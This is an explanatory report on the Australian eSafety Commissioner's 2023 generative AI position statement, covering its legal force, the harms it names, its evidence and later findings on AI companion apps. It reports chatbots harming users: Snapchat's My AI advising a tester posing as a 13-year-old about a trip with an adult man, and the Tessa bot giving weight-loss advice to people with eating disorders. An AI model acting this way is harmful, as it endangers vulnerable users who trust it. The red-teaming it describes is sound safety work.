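# The Australian eSafety Commissioner's 2023 Position Statement on Generative AI

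## What is the statement, and does it bind anyone?

The "Tech Trends Position Statement: Generative AI" is a guidance paper that Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published on 15 August 2023. It describes the harms the regulator expected from AI systems that produce text, images, audio and video, recommends safety measures to the companies that build them, and explains how Australian law already applied. The statement is not legally binding, though some of the steps it recommends are compulsory under other legal instruments, and more have become compulsory since 2023.

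### The regulator and its papers

"eSafety" usually means both the Commissioner, a single office-holder, and the Commissioner's staff. The office began as the "Children's eSafety Commissioner", which took and investigated complaints about cyberbullying of Australian children under the *Enhancing Online Safety for Children Act 2015* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2015). Parliament later widened the remit to all Australians and in 2021 passed the Online Safety Act ("the Act"), which gives eSafety its present powers. Julie Inman Grant has led the office for most of its life. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* covered her statement marking ten years in the role. *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement for Duty of* (McConvey, 2026) described her as the outgoing Commissioner and reported that a committee could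 take over the job.

The Act gives the eSafety Commissioner an unusual mix of educational, advisory and enforcement work. Section 27, reproduced in AustLII's *Online Safety Act 2021* (2021), makes the Commissioner responsible for promoting online safety, coordinating federal departments, funding and evaluating education programs, supporting research, advising the minister and monitoring compliance. Elsewhere, the Act lets the Commissioner order services to remove certain material, including intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown. The force of any document eSafety publishes depends on which kind of work it belongs to, and the position statement was part of its advisory work.

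eSafety produces its "Tech Trends" papers through horizon scanning, the term it uses in *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), a letter to a state parliamentary committee. Staff work with outside specialists to identify a new technology's risks and benefits and the difficulties it may pose for regulation. Other papers in the series cover end-to-end encryption, recommender systems and age assurance (any method of establishing or estimating a user's age). On its index page, *Tech trends and challenges*, eSafety says the information behind the papers underpins its work. A Tech Trends paper therefore has some value to companies as a forecast of what the regulator may later try to require, whatever the paper's legal status.

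### Who contributed, and why in August 2023

eSafety issued the statement in its own name after consulting industry, academics, education providers and the eSafety Youth Council, a group of young people who advise the office. One of the academic contributors was ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. Campbell (2023), in *2023 eSafety Position Statement on Generative AI*, announced on the day of release that eSafety had acknowledged the centre and several researchers. An acknowledgement of that kind is evidence of whom eSafety asked. It doesn't tell anyone whether the researchers agreed with the result.

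eSafety borrowed its definitions from a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI that the federal industry department published in June 2023. The statement's web page, *Generative AI*, defines generative AI in plain language as the use of machine learning to create digital content, such as new text, images, audio and video. Machine learning here means software that picks up statistical patterns from large sets of examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules written by a programmer. eSafety distinguishes generative AI from other AI by its output. For example, a spam filter sorts existing emails, while a chatbot can write a new one.

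Some of this explanation is imprecise. eSafety describes a neural network's parameters as "human-like" factors or limits, but they are numbers that training adjusts, and they aren't especially human. The contrast with prediction is also less clear than it seems, since a chatbot writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. These problems don't affect the legal analysis, because Australian online safety law is mostly about material, such as what an image shows, who can see it and whether the person in it consented. A definition based on what a system produces fits that law well enough, and it covers text chatbots, image generators and voice cloners without treating them separately.

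When the statement came out, ChatGPT was less than nine months old. Microsoft had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, Google had released Bard, and Snapchat, which had many teenage users, had introduced a bot named My AI. eSafety was concerned about this spread as well as about individual products, and expected generative AI to appear across the whole range of online services. Stable Diffusion, one of the image generators on eSafety's list of examples, posed a different problem because its developer had released the model for anyone to download. People could run and alter it on their own computers, and no filter on a company's website could stop them.

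In *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI*, the media release issued with the statement, Inman Grant said that eSafety had that month received its first reports of students using the technology to make sexually explicit content and bully other students with it. Earlier reports had concerned AI-generated child sexual exploitation and abuse material and what she called a "small but growing number" of pornographic deepfakes, meaning realistic but false images or recordings of real people. The release shows that the misuse had begun in Australia and had reached schools, but it gives no counts and so shows very little about how common the misuse was.

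Inman Grant also used the release to argue for acting before the law caught up. She argued that relying only on regulation after the fact would mean chasing each abuse once it had spread, so developers needed to build in protections before launching their products. That is a reasonable case for guidance. eSafety also had a practical reason to issue guidance, which the release doesn't mention. It could publish a paper whenever it liked, while binding rules had to go through a statutory process that was still under way.

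### What the document contains

eSafety begins with the life cycle of a generative AI system and goes on to its risks, harms and opportunities. The opportunities are mostly in eSafety's own line of work, such as detecting harmful material at scale and giving young people support suited to their age. A section on regulatory challenges follows, then one on eSafety's own approach, including its powers under the Act. The recommendations to industry come next. eSafety arranges them under Safety by Design, its standing initiative that asks companies to anticipate and prevent harm while they are still building a product. The initiative has three principles: service provider responsibility, user empowerment and autonomy, and transparency and accountability. The last part is advice for users, for instance on switching off a chatbot's history so that the company doesn't train on their conversations.

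eSafety leaves several AI risks to other Australian regulators. Competition and consumer protection belong to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, media regulation to the Australian Communications and Media Authority, privacy to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, and human rights to the Australian Human Rights Commission. The first three and eSafety meet in the Digital Platform Regulators Forum, or DP-REG, where they share information on problems that cross their boundaries. In July 2023 the four made a joint submission on the industry department's discussion paper, and as eSafety told the New South Wales committee, the forum had made generative AI a priority for 2023–24.

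eSafety sometimes raises concerns outside its own remit. In the August release, Inman Grant complained that developers were training AI on huge datasets of unknown balance and quality, and so reinforcing stereotypes and perpetuating discrimination. The worry is fair, but discrimination falls mainly to the human rights body, and eSafety has no general power over what goes into a training set. The statement therefore probably describes a wider set of problems than eSafety can act on.

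### Its legal standing

Two paragraphs of section 27 could have authorised the statement. Under paragraph (i) the Commissioner may publish reports and papers about online safety. Under paragraph (p) the Commissioner may write guidelines or statements that recommend best practice and are directed towards resolving incidents involving material on an online service. Under subsection 27(5) these guidelines and statements "are not legislative instruments", meaning they are not rules with the force of law made under a power delegated by Parliament. Although the words "position statement" suggest paragraph (p), paragraph (i) looks like the better fit because much of the statement concerns design decisions that a company takes before any incident happens. Whichever paragraph applies, it does not oblige a company to do anything.

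eSafety acknowledged as much, in a footnote. According to note 84 of the statement, the steps that eSafety can enforce are those in industry codes and industry standards. To see what that leaves out, one needs to know what material the codes and standards deal with and how they work.

The Act sorts restricted content into two classes, based on the national scheme that also rates films and computer games. Class 1 is material that the scheme would refuse to classify, including CSEA material and material that promotes terrorism. Class 2 is material that the scheme would restrict to adults, chiefly pornography. Broadly, the Act aims to get rid of class 1 material and keep class 2 material away from children. A synthetic image can fall into either class, because classification depends on what the image depicts, however it was made.

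The codes and standards divide the classes into lettered subclasses. Mondaq's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content*, a law firm's summary, explains that the earlier codes and standards dealt with classes 1A and 1B, which are mainly illegal content such as CSEA material. Nine later codes cover class 1C and class 2, which are mainly pornography, including simulated pornography such as deepfakes. Class 1C is formally part of class 1, but the codes handle it alongside pornography because the concern with both is children's access.

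An industry code is a set of rules that industry bodies draft for one section of the online industry and eSafety then registers. eSafety writes industry standards itself. The current text of the *Online Safety Act 2021* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021) provides for public consultation on standards and lets a standard prevail over an inconsistent code. A company that breaches a code can be penalised only if it then defies a direction from eSafety to comply, whereas a company that breaches a standard can be penalised straight away.

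The Basic Online Safety Expectations, a list of steps that the government expects online services to take, fall between guidance and these rules. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025) says that compliance with them is not mandatory. However, eSafety can make a company report on the steps it takes, and then publish its view of whether the company has met the Expectations. A government impact analysis, the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*, calls the Expectations "unenforceable". This is accurate for the steps themselves, but eSafety's *Online Safety Act Fact sheet* mentions civil penalties for companies that fail to report.

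| Instrument | Who writes it | Must a company follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Position statement | eSafety | No |
| Basic Online Safety Expectations | The communications minister | No, but it must report on its compliance if eSafety requires it to |
| Industry code | Industry bodies, with registration by eSafety | Yes, with a penalty for defying a direction to comply |
| Industry standard | eSafety | Yes, with a penalty for the breach itself |

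Note 84 is accurate, but in August 2023 most of the rules it referred readers to did not yet exist for generative AI. According to the media release, eSafety had recently registered codes that would "soon" require some social media services to detect and remove child sexual exploitation material. It was still considering a revised code for search engines that dealt with generative AI directly. It was also still developing the standard for designated internet services, the Act's category for websites and apps that are neither social media nor mainly for communication. Many stand-alone image generators and chatbots belong in that category. The Federal Register of Legislation (2022) now lists their standard among the instruments made under the Act, with 2024 in its title. At first, then, the statement was nearly the only detailed account of what the regulator wanted from the makers of those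 products, and following it was optional. eSafety could already order the removal of particular material, but only after someone had made and posted it.

### No revision by late 2026

eSafety has not replaced the text. Its list of Tech Trends papers, as of April 2026, still dated the generative AI entry to August 2023, and the statement's own page, which eSafety last updated on 4 August 2026, still offered the 2023 document for download. The examples on that page include Bing Chat, Google Bard and DALL-E 2, all names from the 2023 market. eSafety does revise papers in this series when it chooses to: its July 2024 paper on age assurance expands and updates earlier work. On generative AI it has added separate publications instead, among them a paper on AI and child sexual exploitation and an advisory for schools on sharing photographs of students.

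The law around the statement is changing. On 25 November 2026 Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care, which makes online services responsible for reducing the risk of harm in advance. The government says it covers AI chatbots, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk of multibillion-dollar* (2026). It takes effect in a year and replaces the online codes, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). The September draft, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), had a schedule repealing both the codes and the standards 12 months after Royal Assent. The existing scheme stays in force until the duty starts.

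Guidance from eSafety would probably carry more weight under the new law. Mallesons' *Digital Duty of Care* (2026), a law firm's reading of the September draft, notes that eSafety may publish guidelines to help companies meet the duty, though following them may not guarantee compliance. The guidelines would not themselves be binding, but a company that disregarded them would have to justify that choice under an enforceable duty. No company has ever had to do that with the 2023 statement.

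## Which harms does it identify, and how good was its evidence?

eSafety sorted the risks of generative AI into three categories: systems that fail to perform as expected, systems that people use maliciously, and systems that people overuse or use recklessly. The sorting matters because the remedies differ. Testing before launch can catch many failures, but it does less to stop a determined person who wants the harmful output. Nor will it help much when an organisation gives a chatbot a job that needed a trained human. Some of eSafety's own examples fit two categories at once.

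eSafety also named features of the technology that drive the risk. One is personalisation: a system that can adapt a maths lesson to one child can adapt a manipulative message to that child too. Another is wide access, since many of the tools cost little or nothing and require no technical skill. The speed of development adds to both, because it leaves companies little time to test a product and leaves schools and regulators little time to understand it.

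Much of the statement's evidence consists of press reports, company blogs and foreign studies, as there was little else to cite at that early stage. The statement is much stronger on which harms can happen than on how often they do, since a news story about one bad conversation shows only that a harm is possible.

### Child sexual exploitation and abuse material

People can use image generators to produce wholly synthetic images of child sexual abuse, or to turn an ordinary photograph of a real child into a sexual one. eSafety treated both as serious harms. It also expected offenders to automate grooming (winning a child's trust in order to abuse them) and warned that synthetic images would make it harder for police to identify real victims.

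For AI-generated child sexual abuse images, eSafety relied on *Generative ML and CSAM*, a June 2023 paper by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse, and Melissa Stroebel and Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn, an American child-protection nonprofit. They traced the problem to image models that developers had released for anyone to modify. In a sample of files from online communities of offenders, they found that fewer than 1% were photorealistic AI images. The share was growing, and they expected images indistinguishable from photographs to become common very soon.

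This is some of the best evidence in the statement because the researchers examined what offenders were sharing instead of relying on anecdotes. Thorn has an interest in the subject because it develops detection software, but a finding of less than 1% is unlikely to be exaggerated. The finding supports a warning about the near future better than a claim that synthetic material was already widespread.

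The difficulty of identifying victims has since become clearer. eSafety's *Generative AI and child safety* (2025) cites a finding from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes abuse material, that some synthetic images are now "visually indistinguishable" from real ones. An investigator may therefore spend days looking for a child who doesn't exist, which delays the search for real victims. Stanford researchers also heard anecdotally of offenders who tried to pass off real abuse images as synthetic.

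That burden on investigators is also a good answer to the claim that a wholly synthetic image harms nobody. eSafety adds that some synthetic images depict real survivors, who may suffer again on learning of them, and that the material may contribute to a culture that takes abuse less seriously. The point about survivors is convincing but applies only to images based on real people. The cultural claim applies to all synthetic images, but it is much harder to test.

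Automated grooming had the weakest support. *Concerns over AI grooming, bullying and sexual images* (Giannini) reported that eSafety staff told a parliamentary hearing on AI in education that chatbots starting conversations with children at scale were a potential risk. Three years later there was little sign that this had become the normal method, at least in the related crime of sexual extortion, in which an offender threatens to share intimate images unless the victim pays or sends more. *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech's response to child sexual abuse* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that offenders were still repeating recognisable scripts across thousands of approaches. A chatbot that wrote a new message for each victim would leave fewer repeated phrases to find, though offenders may use chatbots in ways that a study of scripts would miss.

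### Deepfakes

eSafety's main statistic on deepfakes came from Deeptrace, a Dutch company that sold deepfake detection. In 2019 it counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were non-consensual pornography. The people in the pornographic videos were almost all women, and most were actresses or singers.

The 96% figure is good evidence of what people were using deepfakes for, but it doesn't measure how many people had become victims. Deeptrace also made its count three years before the image generators that prompted the statement. Making a deepfake in 2019 usually took some skill and many pictures of the target, which helps explain why so many targets were famous. The count could not have shown how many offenders of a different kind there would be, such as students with one photograph of a classmate.

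Inman Grant told a parliamentary committee in 2024 that explicit deepfakes had increased by as much as 550% year on year since 2019, according to The Nightly's *Survivors and advocates plea for Labor's deepfake pornography laws to go further*. At that rate, Deeptrace's 14,678 videos would have become about 26 million in four years. The figure probably comes from Home Security Heroes, an American consumer website, which counted 95,820 deepfake videos in 2023, about 550% more than Deeptrace's total. If so, she presented four years of growth as an annual rate. She also said that 98% of deepfake material was pornographic, which matches another of the website's main figures. Both figures describe the internet as a whole, not complaints from Australians.

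eSafety's other main source was a public warning that the FBI issued in June 2023. The bureau said that since April more victims of sexual extortion had reported fake images or videos, which offenders had made from material on social media or from video chats. This was more recent than Deeptrace's work and closer to what eSafety handles. However, the FBI gave no count of the cases that involved fakes, so eSafety could not tell from the warning whether they were a large part of the problem.

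A deepfake can harm its target even when everyone knows it is fake. Some deepfakes depend on deception, such as a cloned voice that asks a relative for money, and fail once the listener spots the trick. But a sexual deepfake humiliates the person in it because other people see her in a sexual scene she never agreed to. Extortion can work for the same reason, since a teenager who knows the picture is false may still pay to keep it from classmates. Labelling such an image as AI-generated therefore does little for the victim. Consistent with this, eSafety treats deepfake pornography of adults as image-based abuse, the same category it uses for real intimate images shared without consent, according to its *Senate Standing Committee Opening Statement*.

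eSafety has more trouble with fakes that aren't sexual. In its submission to the federal parliament's AI inquiry, which The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026) quoted, it gave the examples of a face swap, a fake dance video and a harmful meme. These can cause deep distress, but eSafety may be unable to seek their removal unless they meet the threshold of one of its complaint schemes.

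### Chatbots

The statement's chatbot evidence consisted largely of incidents. In one, Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, signed up to Snapchat's My AI as a 13-year-old girl. The bot gave friendly advice about a trip with a 31-year-old man and about a first sexual experience. One test by an adult can't show how often real children received such answers, but it is enough to show that Snapchat had released the bot to a young audience without a reliable safeguard against an obvious danger.

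The other incident involved Tessa, a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity. The charity withdrew Tessa in mid-2023 after the chatbot gave weight-loss advice to people who had come for help with eating disorders. Researchers had designed Tessa to give scripted replies, but the company that ran it had later added generative features. The charity was closing its staffed helpline at the time. Tessa is therefore an example of a system that failed to perform as expected, and arguably of reckless use.

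eSafety was also concerned about children who disclose abuse to a chatbot. A teacher or counsellor knows how to respond and often has a legal duty to report. A chatbot might miss the disclosure altogether, or give a sympathetic answer and alert nobody. In 2023 this was mostly a matter of foresight, but there is now Australian survey evidence. Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a summary on an independent MP's website, reports a survey of 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 by the Australian Cybercrime Observatory. Of those who had experienced online sexual victimisation, 18.7% had told an AI chatbot about it, while 13.2% had told a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline. More than a third had told no person at all.

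eSafety's concern looks well placed given these numbers, but they don't show that the chatbots answered badly. A child who would otherwise have told nobody might be better off if a chatbot directed them to a helpline, while one who would have told a teacher is probably worse off. The survey summary doesn't give the number of children in each position.

There is less evidence on heavy use. eSafety's *New safety advisory warns unrestricted chatbots threaten child development* describes children spending hours a day with chatbots that discuss sex, drug-taking, self-harm and eating disorders without restriction, and warns of dependency. It gives no figure for how many children do so. eSafety later used its reporting powers to examine the safety measures of four AI companion services (chatbots that simulate a personal relationship) and published the results in March 2026, according to its *Log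 207 Document Set* (2026).

### Terrorism, hate and bias

eSafety gave less space to terrorism, hate and bias. Extremists could use generative AI to produce propaganda cheaply and adapt it to different audiences, and people could use it to produce hateful material in bulk. On bias, eSafety cited research into DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which had depicted white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director". That is a clear finding about one model and a narrow set of prompts. It is evidence of stereotyping and has little to do with deliberate hate. On terrorism, eSafety was still writing in terms of possibility in October 2026. The Queenslander quoted its submission as saying that cheap, sophisticated extremist material had "the potential to contribute to radicalisation".

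### Benefits

Of the benefits eSafety named, detecting harmful content has a stronger case than supporting young people. eSafety reported in a 2025 paper that AI was already identifying new CSEA material and sorting suspected files for human review, which saves time and may spare staff from looking at some of the images. The paper also describes My Pictures Matter, a project of the Australian Federal Police and Monash University that asks adults to contribute ordinary childhood photographs, with their consent, so that researchers can train software to recognise safe images of children without taking pictures from the web.

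The benefit to young people depends on chatbots doing better than My AI and Tessa did at the same tasks. eSafety seems to have become more wary of this use of chatbots. The Queenslander reported that eSafety's October 2026 submission raised the concern that victims of abuse might turn to chatbots instead of trauma-trained experts.

### Did complaints rise as eSafety predicted?

eSafety was candid in 2023 about its own caseload. It had received only a "small number" of complaints about deepfakes and had seen no significant rise in sexual extortion involving them, but it predicted an increase. The starting point was very low. At the hearing on AI in education, Giannini reported, eSafety said that it had received complaints about digitally manipulated images but had not yet had to deal with AI-generated ones. Its first reports about students came in August. eSafety put no number or date on its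 forecast, so almost any growth would have confirmed it.

eSafety recorded 218% more reports of AI-generated CSEA material in 2024 than in 2023. It did not publish the underlying numbers, and a rise from 10 to 32 would give about the same percentage as a rise from 1,000 to 3,180. For comparison, it cited the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, which received 4,700 reports involving AI-generated material in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Those are actual counts, but they come from services around the world and are weak evidence about Australia.

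In June 2025 eSafety announced that reports from under-18s about digitally altered intimate images had "more than doubled" in 18 months compared with the total for the previous seven years. This could mean that the 18 months produced more than twice as many reports as the seven years, in which case reports were arriving over nine times as fast as before. It could also mean that the running total had doubled, which would make the rate nearly five times as high. eSafety blamed the rise on nudify apps, although the category includes images altered without AI. Four in five of the reports involved the targeting of females.

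Even so, deepfakes remained a minor part of eSafety's work. In October 2025, Scott and Bita's *Deepfake images app risks 'harm on steroids'* reported Inman Grant as saying that reports of deepfake image-based abuse had doubled in 18 months and that school incidents were occurring at least weekly, but that these reports were still "a small proportion". In January 2026, there was an international outcry over sexualised images from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Cyber Daily quoted Inman Grant at the time as saying that reports had doubled since late 2025, while eSafety's own release described an increase from "almost none to several" over the same period and called the number small. These accounts can both be true, because a small number of reports can double and still be small.

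Other figures are much larger, but they count every kind of complaint and don't show how many involved AI. The Australian Jewish News' *Public hearings* reported that total complaints to eSafety rose from 55,000 in the year to June 2025 to 108,000 in the year to June 2026.

The evidence on sexual extortion has a similar problem, because neither of two counts for 2025 separates the cases that involved deepfakes. eSafety's *Swipe right for sextortion* gives more than 3,300 reports for the year, 86% of them from males, and Women's Agenda's *Sextortion is rising and eSafety says Big Tech isn't doing enough* gives 2,206 for the second half. If the two use the same definition, reports rose steeply, with about two-thirds coming in the last six months. In the scam that eSafety describes, the fake is often the attractive stranger and the victim sends real pictures, whereas the FBI had warned about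 fake pictures of the victim. So eSafety's forecast about deepfakes in sexual extortion remains untested, even though sexual extortion has become a bigger problem.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of how common a harm is. Many victims tell nobody, and eSafety said in June 2025 that it suspected its figures were "not the whole picture". In the same release, it urged schools to report deepfakes and gave them a guide to doing so. If schools followed that advice, reports would rise even without more incidents.

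The Australian Cybercrime Observatory's survey avoids this problem by asking young people directly. According to Kate Chaney's summary, AI was involved in 26% of cases of non-consensual sharing of sexual images, and at least one respondent in 25 had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18 or had a close friend who had. The second figure includes friends, so the share of respondents who were victims themselves must be lower, and two respondents might have had the same friend in mind. There is no equivalent survey from 2023, so nobody can say how fast the problem has grown.

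The survey also found that AI played a part in 26.6% of boys' online sexual victimisation and 9% of girls', whereas most of the under-18 reports to eSafety were about females. This difference may be partly because the survey covers more kinds of abuse than altered intimate images. Girls also experience more online sexual victimisation overall, so a smaller percentage of their cases could still be a large number. Boys may also be less willing to report, so a regulator that looked only at its complaints could easily overlook them.

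eSafety gave evidence to the federal AI inquiry on 20 October 2026, probably before the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which Parliament had set up that August according to Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *From patchwork to playbook*. The Queenslander reported that eSafety described increasing incidents of teenage boys making sexualised deepfakes of girls from publicly available photographs, and that eight widely used nudify services had left Australia or added restrictions after enforcement action. The news report contains no complaint totals. It supports the direction of the 2023 forecast, but it doesn't settle how large the increase has been or whether the action against nudify services has begun to slow it.

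## What does it ask developers to do, and have they done it?

eSafety asks developers to work on safety from the first business plan onwards, and the statement lists seventeen measures for doing so. It leaves each company to decide how far to take them. When eSafety compelled four AI companion companies to describe their safeguards two years later, every one of them had adopted part of the list, but none had a robust way to check a user's age.

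### The ten-stage life cycle

eSafety divides the life of a generative AI system into ten stages. A company makes a business case, selects data, trains a model and refines it. After the release, users engage with the product, it generates material for them, and their feedback helps the company to adjust it. Users then disseminate the material, often on services that the developer doesn't control. In the last stage, reintegration, some of that material ends up in the data that developers use to train later models.

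Safety work at one stage can't fully replace work at another. If a company trains a model on harmful material, it can try to block harmful outputs later, but filters will miss some. If it cleans the data carefully but does nothing else, it won't learn how teenagers use the product. Reintegration also turns the sequence into a loop, so a mistake in one version can come back in the next. For example, a chatbot that learns from sexual conversations with some users may bring sexual content into conversations with others.

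Several companies may share one life cycle. Often one firm selects the data and trains the model, and another offers a chatbot that children use. The second firm can't redo the early stages and may not know what happened in them.

### The measures

eSafety arranges the measures under the three Safety by Design principles. Service provider responsibility means that the company carries the burden of safety and doesn't leave it to users. User empowerment and autonomy means that people have some control over what the product does to them and to their data. Transparency and accountability means that the company publishes enough about its safety work for outsiders to check it. The main measures fit under the principles like this:

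| Principle | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Service provider responsibility | Accountable and properly resourced safety teams; risk assessment; red-teaming; stress tests by people of varied backgrounds; age-appropriate design with age assurance; escalation paths |
| User empowerment and autonomy | Informed consent to the collection and use of data; support and reporting tools inside the product |
| Transparency and accountability | Watermarking; model cards; regular evaluation and outside audits; access for researchers |

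An accountable team consists of named staff who answer for safety and have the money and authority to act. Before launch, they do a risk assessment to work out whom the product might harm and how. Testers then red-team the system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They need the risk assessment because, without knowing which harms are likely, they may spend their time on the wrong ones.

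Age assurance ranges from asking for a date of birth to checking an identity document. Children can get past the weakest checks by lying. The strongest collect sensitive information from everyone, including adults, which is in some tension with the measures on consent and data.

An escalation path is a set route for passing a serious case from software to someone who can deal with it, such as the police for abuse material or a crisis service for a suicidal user. Watermarking labels a system's output as AI-generated, either visibly or through a hidden signal that software can read. It is mostly useful after the material has left the developer's service, when another platform or an investigator needs to know where an image came from.

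A model card is a short document in which the developer describes what a model is for, what went into it and where it performs badly. Its value depends on the developer's candour, so outside audits and researcher access are better evidence. An auditor usually answers questions the company has agreed to, while an independent researcher can ask questions the company would rather avoid.

### An AI companion for teenagers

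A company planning an AI companion for anyone aged 13 or over should put someone in charge of safety and assess the risks at the business-case stage. It might conclude that a product with romantic role-play shouldn't be open to 13-year-olds. Changing the plan then would cost less than changing the product after launch.

When the company selects data, it screens out abuse material and sexual role-play. During training and refinement, it teaches the model to decline sexual conversations and to offer help when users talk about self-harm. Red-teamers then pose as teenagers, as Aza Raskin did with Snapchat's My AI. They need to hold long conversations, because a chatbot that behaves well for ten messages may not after several hundred.

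A company offering an AI companion has to have age assurance and a model card ready by release. While teenagers are using the companion, the company has to check both their messages and its replies, remind them that they are talking to software, and have an escalation path for users in danger. For the feedback stage, it needs a reporting tool and enough staff to read the reports. If the companion makes pictures, the company has to watermark them at generation for the watermark to help once they are shared. Before using conversations for further training, the company needs users' informed consent and a way to remove harmful exchanges. Auditors could examine any of these measures, though they would probably learn most after release, when real conversations exist.

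### No thresholds, deadlines or tests of success

This company couldn't tell from the list when it had done enough. eSafety doesn't specify how accurate an age check must be, or how many red-team attacks may succeed before a company should delay a launch. A company could spend one afternoon on red-teaming, ignore the results and still truthfully claim to have adopted the measure. eSafety sets no deadline either, though its 2023 media release described the measures as ones that industry "can adopt immediately".

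Leaving the list this loose is defensible. A text companion, an image generator and a voice cloner fail in different ways, and no single test would suit all three. In August 2023 the industry had few agreed methods for measuring safety, so any number eSafety chose might have been arbitrary and would soon have been out of date. A numerical target can also lead developers to focus on passing the test and neglect harms it doesn't cover. Companies also differ in size, and eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, the report on the four companies, calls red-teaming every model best practice but accepts that a service may lack the skills, budget or staff to do it.

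These are good reasons not to prescribe a method or a score, but weaker reasons for setting no minimum outcomes. eSafety could have asked, for example, that any chatbot that detects talk of suicide direct the user to a crisis service. Such a requirement costs little, doesn't depend on the technology, and can be tested by anyone outside the company. Australia's codes on age-restricted material now require companion chatbots to provide crisis and mental health information, according to eSafety's March 2026 release, so it was evidently possible to write such a rule.

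### Open and closed models

eSafety took no side in the statement between open models, which anyone can download, like Stable Diffusion, and closed models, which the developer keeps on its own computers and offers through an app or a paid connection. Open release allows independent researchers to study a model and small firms to build on it without asking permission. But as eSafety conceded, people who have a copy can remove its safeguards. The developer of a closed model can repair or withdraw it, though outsiders then have to take much of its safety on trust.

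Neutrality about how developers release their models is reasonable for a regulator that can't make that decision for them, but it means that some of the listed measures don't work for open models. Age assurance, message filters, reporting tools and escalation paths all need a service operator, and there isn't one when a person runs a model on a home computer. For open models, most of the protection has to come before release, particularly from the choice of data, and users can undo some of it with further training.

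Safety measures can also apply to the sites that distribute open models. eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) says that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, changed its terms after eSafety approached it. The new terms require people who upload powerful models to take steps to prevent CSEA and pro-terror material. This gives Hugging Face grounds to remove a model, but it doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

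Companies that build products on open models still run a service, and can filter a model's inputs and outputs. eSafety holds them responsible for doing so even when they can't know what data an outside developer used. This seems right, and it matters in practice because Character.AI, Nomi and Chub AI all used some models that members of sharing platforms had modified, and Chub AI used only such models.

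### What four AI companion services had in place

On 16 October 2025 eSafety gave legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. The notices required them to report on how they were meeting the Basic Online Safety Expectations, with penalties of up to A$825,000 a day for failing to comply, according to eSafety's announcement. eSafety asked how, from July to September 2025, the companies checked ages, enforced their own terms, staffed their safety work, tested their models, screened training data, and handled users' messages and the chatbots' replies. These questions cover many of the same topics as the 2023 statement.

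eSafety published the findings in March 2026. All four services relied on app store ratings, on users stating their own age, or on both. App store ratings were a poor substitute for a check, since Apple's age controls applied only if a parent had switched on parental controls. Three of the services banned users whom they found to be under the minimum age, while Chai did nothing. Before it left the country, Chub AI restricted some of its companions in Australia, but the message that told users about the restriction added "Please use a VPN", which is a way to get around it.

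The services differed more on other safeguards:

| Service | When a user's message mentioned self-harm | Checks for CSEA material | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Directed the user to support | All relevant models | 37 |
| Chai | Did not direct the user to support, according to eSafety | Incomplete | 6.5 |
| Nomi | Did not direct the user to support | Incomplete | None dedicated, out of 7 staff |
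| Chub AI | Did not detect it | Incomplete for messages, none for replies | None dedicated |

Character.AI, the largest of the four, did best. It had a separate version for under-18s with stricter filters, fewer characters and a notification after an hour's use. But it had no robust age check, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 18 got the adult version. When it found CSEA material in users' messages, it reported previously confirmed material to the American clearing house but not new material. It also didn't ban users for requesting CSEA material unless the system produced some. Nomi suspended repeat offenders for seven days, which eSafety considered inappropriate for unlawful material. Neither Nomi nor Chai warned offending users that they might be committing a crime, or told eSafety that it reported the material to any authority.

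All four companies said that they did red-teaming, which is one of the 2023 measures. Chai and Character.AI said that they regularly tested every model in use and retrained their filters when they found a fault. Nomi and Chub AI tested only some of their models, and Chub AI made no changes as a result. The statement's list of measures includes no test of success, so what each of the four companies did counts as red-teaming.

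Reintegration turned out to be ordinary practice at Character.AI, Chai and Nomi, which all used their users' past conversations to adjust their models. Each described some screening for harmful content first, and Chai also used a "family friendly score" to penalise bad replies. eSafety's concern about reintegration therefore applied to real products, at least among companion services, even if it may have looked remote in 2023.

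Some of the published findings are inconsistent. eSafety lists Chai among the services that failed to direct users to help with self-harm, yet it also records Chai's claim that flagged messages went to a different model, which offered "resources and de-escalation". For Nomi, the text puts the share of models that had no check for self-harm material in their replies at 17%, but the description of the related chart puts it at 83%. If Nomi used six models, which would fit its other percentages, those figures would mean one unchecked model and five, respectively. The share of models is also a crude measure, because one model may handle most of the conversations.

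The number of user reports is also a poor guide to safety. Character.AI confirmed 1,527 reports about CSEA material in the three months, and Nomi confirmed two. But Character.AI had many more users, and it had moderators to confirm reports. A service without moderators could have a low count simply because nobody confirms reports.

### How much the notices can show

eSafety did not test any of the products, so the findings are what the companies said about themselves. The companies had a legal duty to answer truthfully, and several of the answers were embarrassing enough to be believable. It is harder to know what to make of the favourable ones. Even an honest company may not know how well its safeguards work. Chub AI had no error rates for its tools, Nomi had stopped recording them for some of its tools and never knew them for others, and Chai could offer only "high", "medium" or "low".

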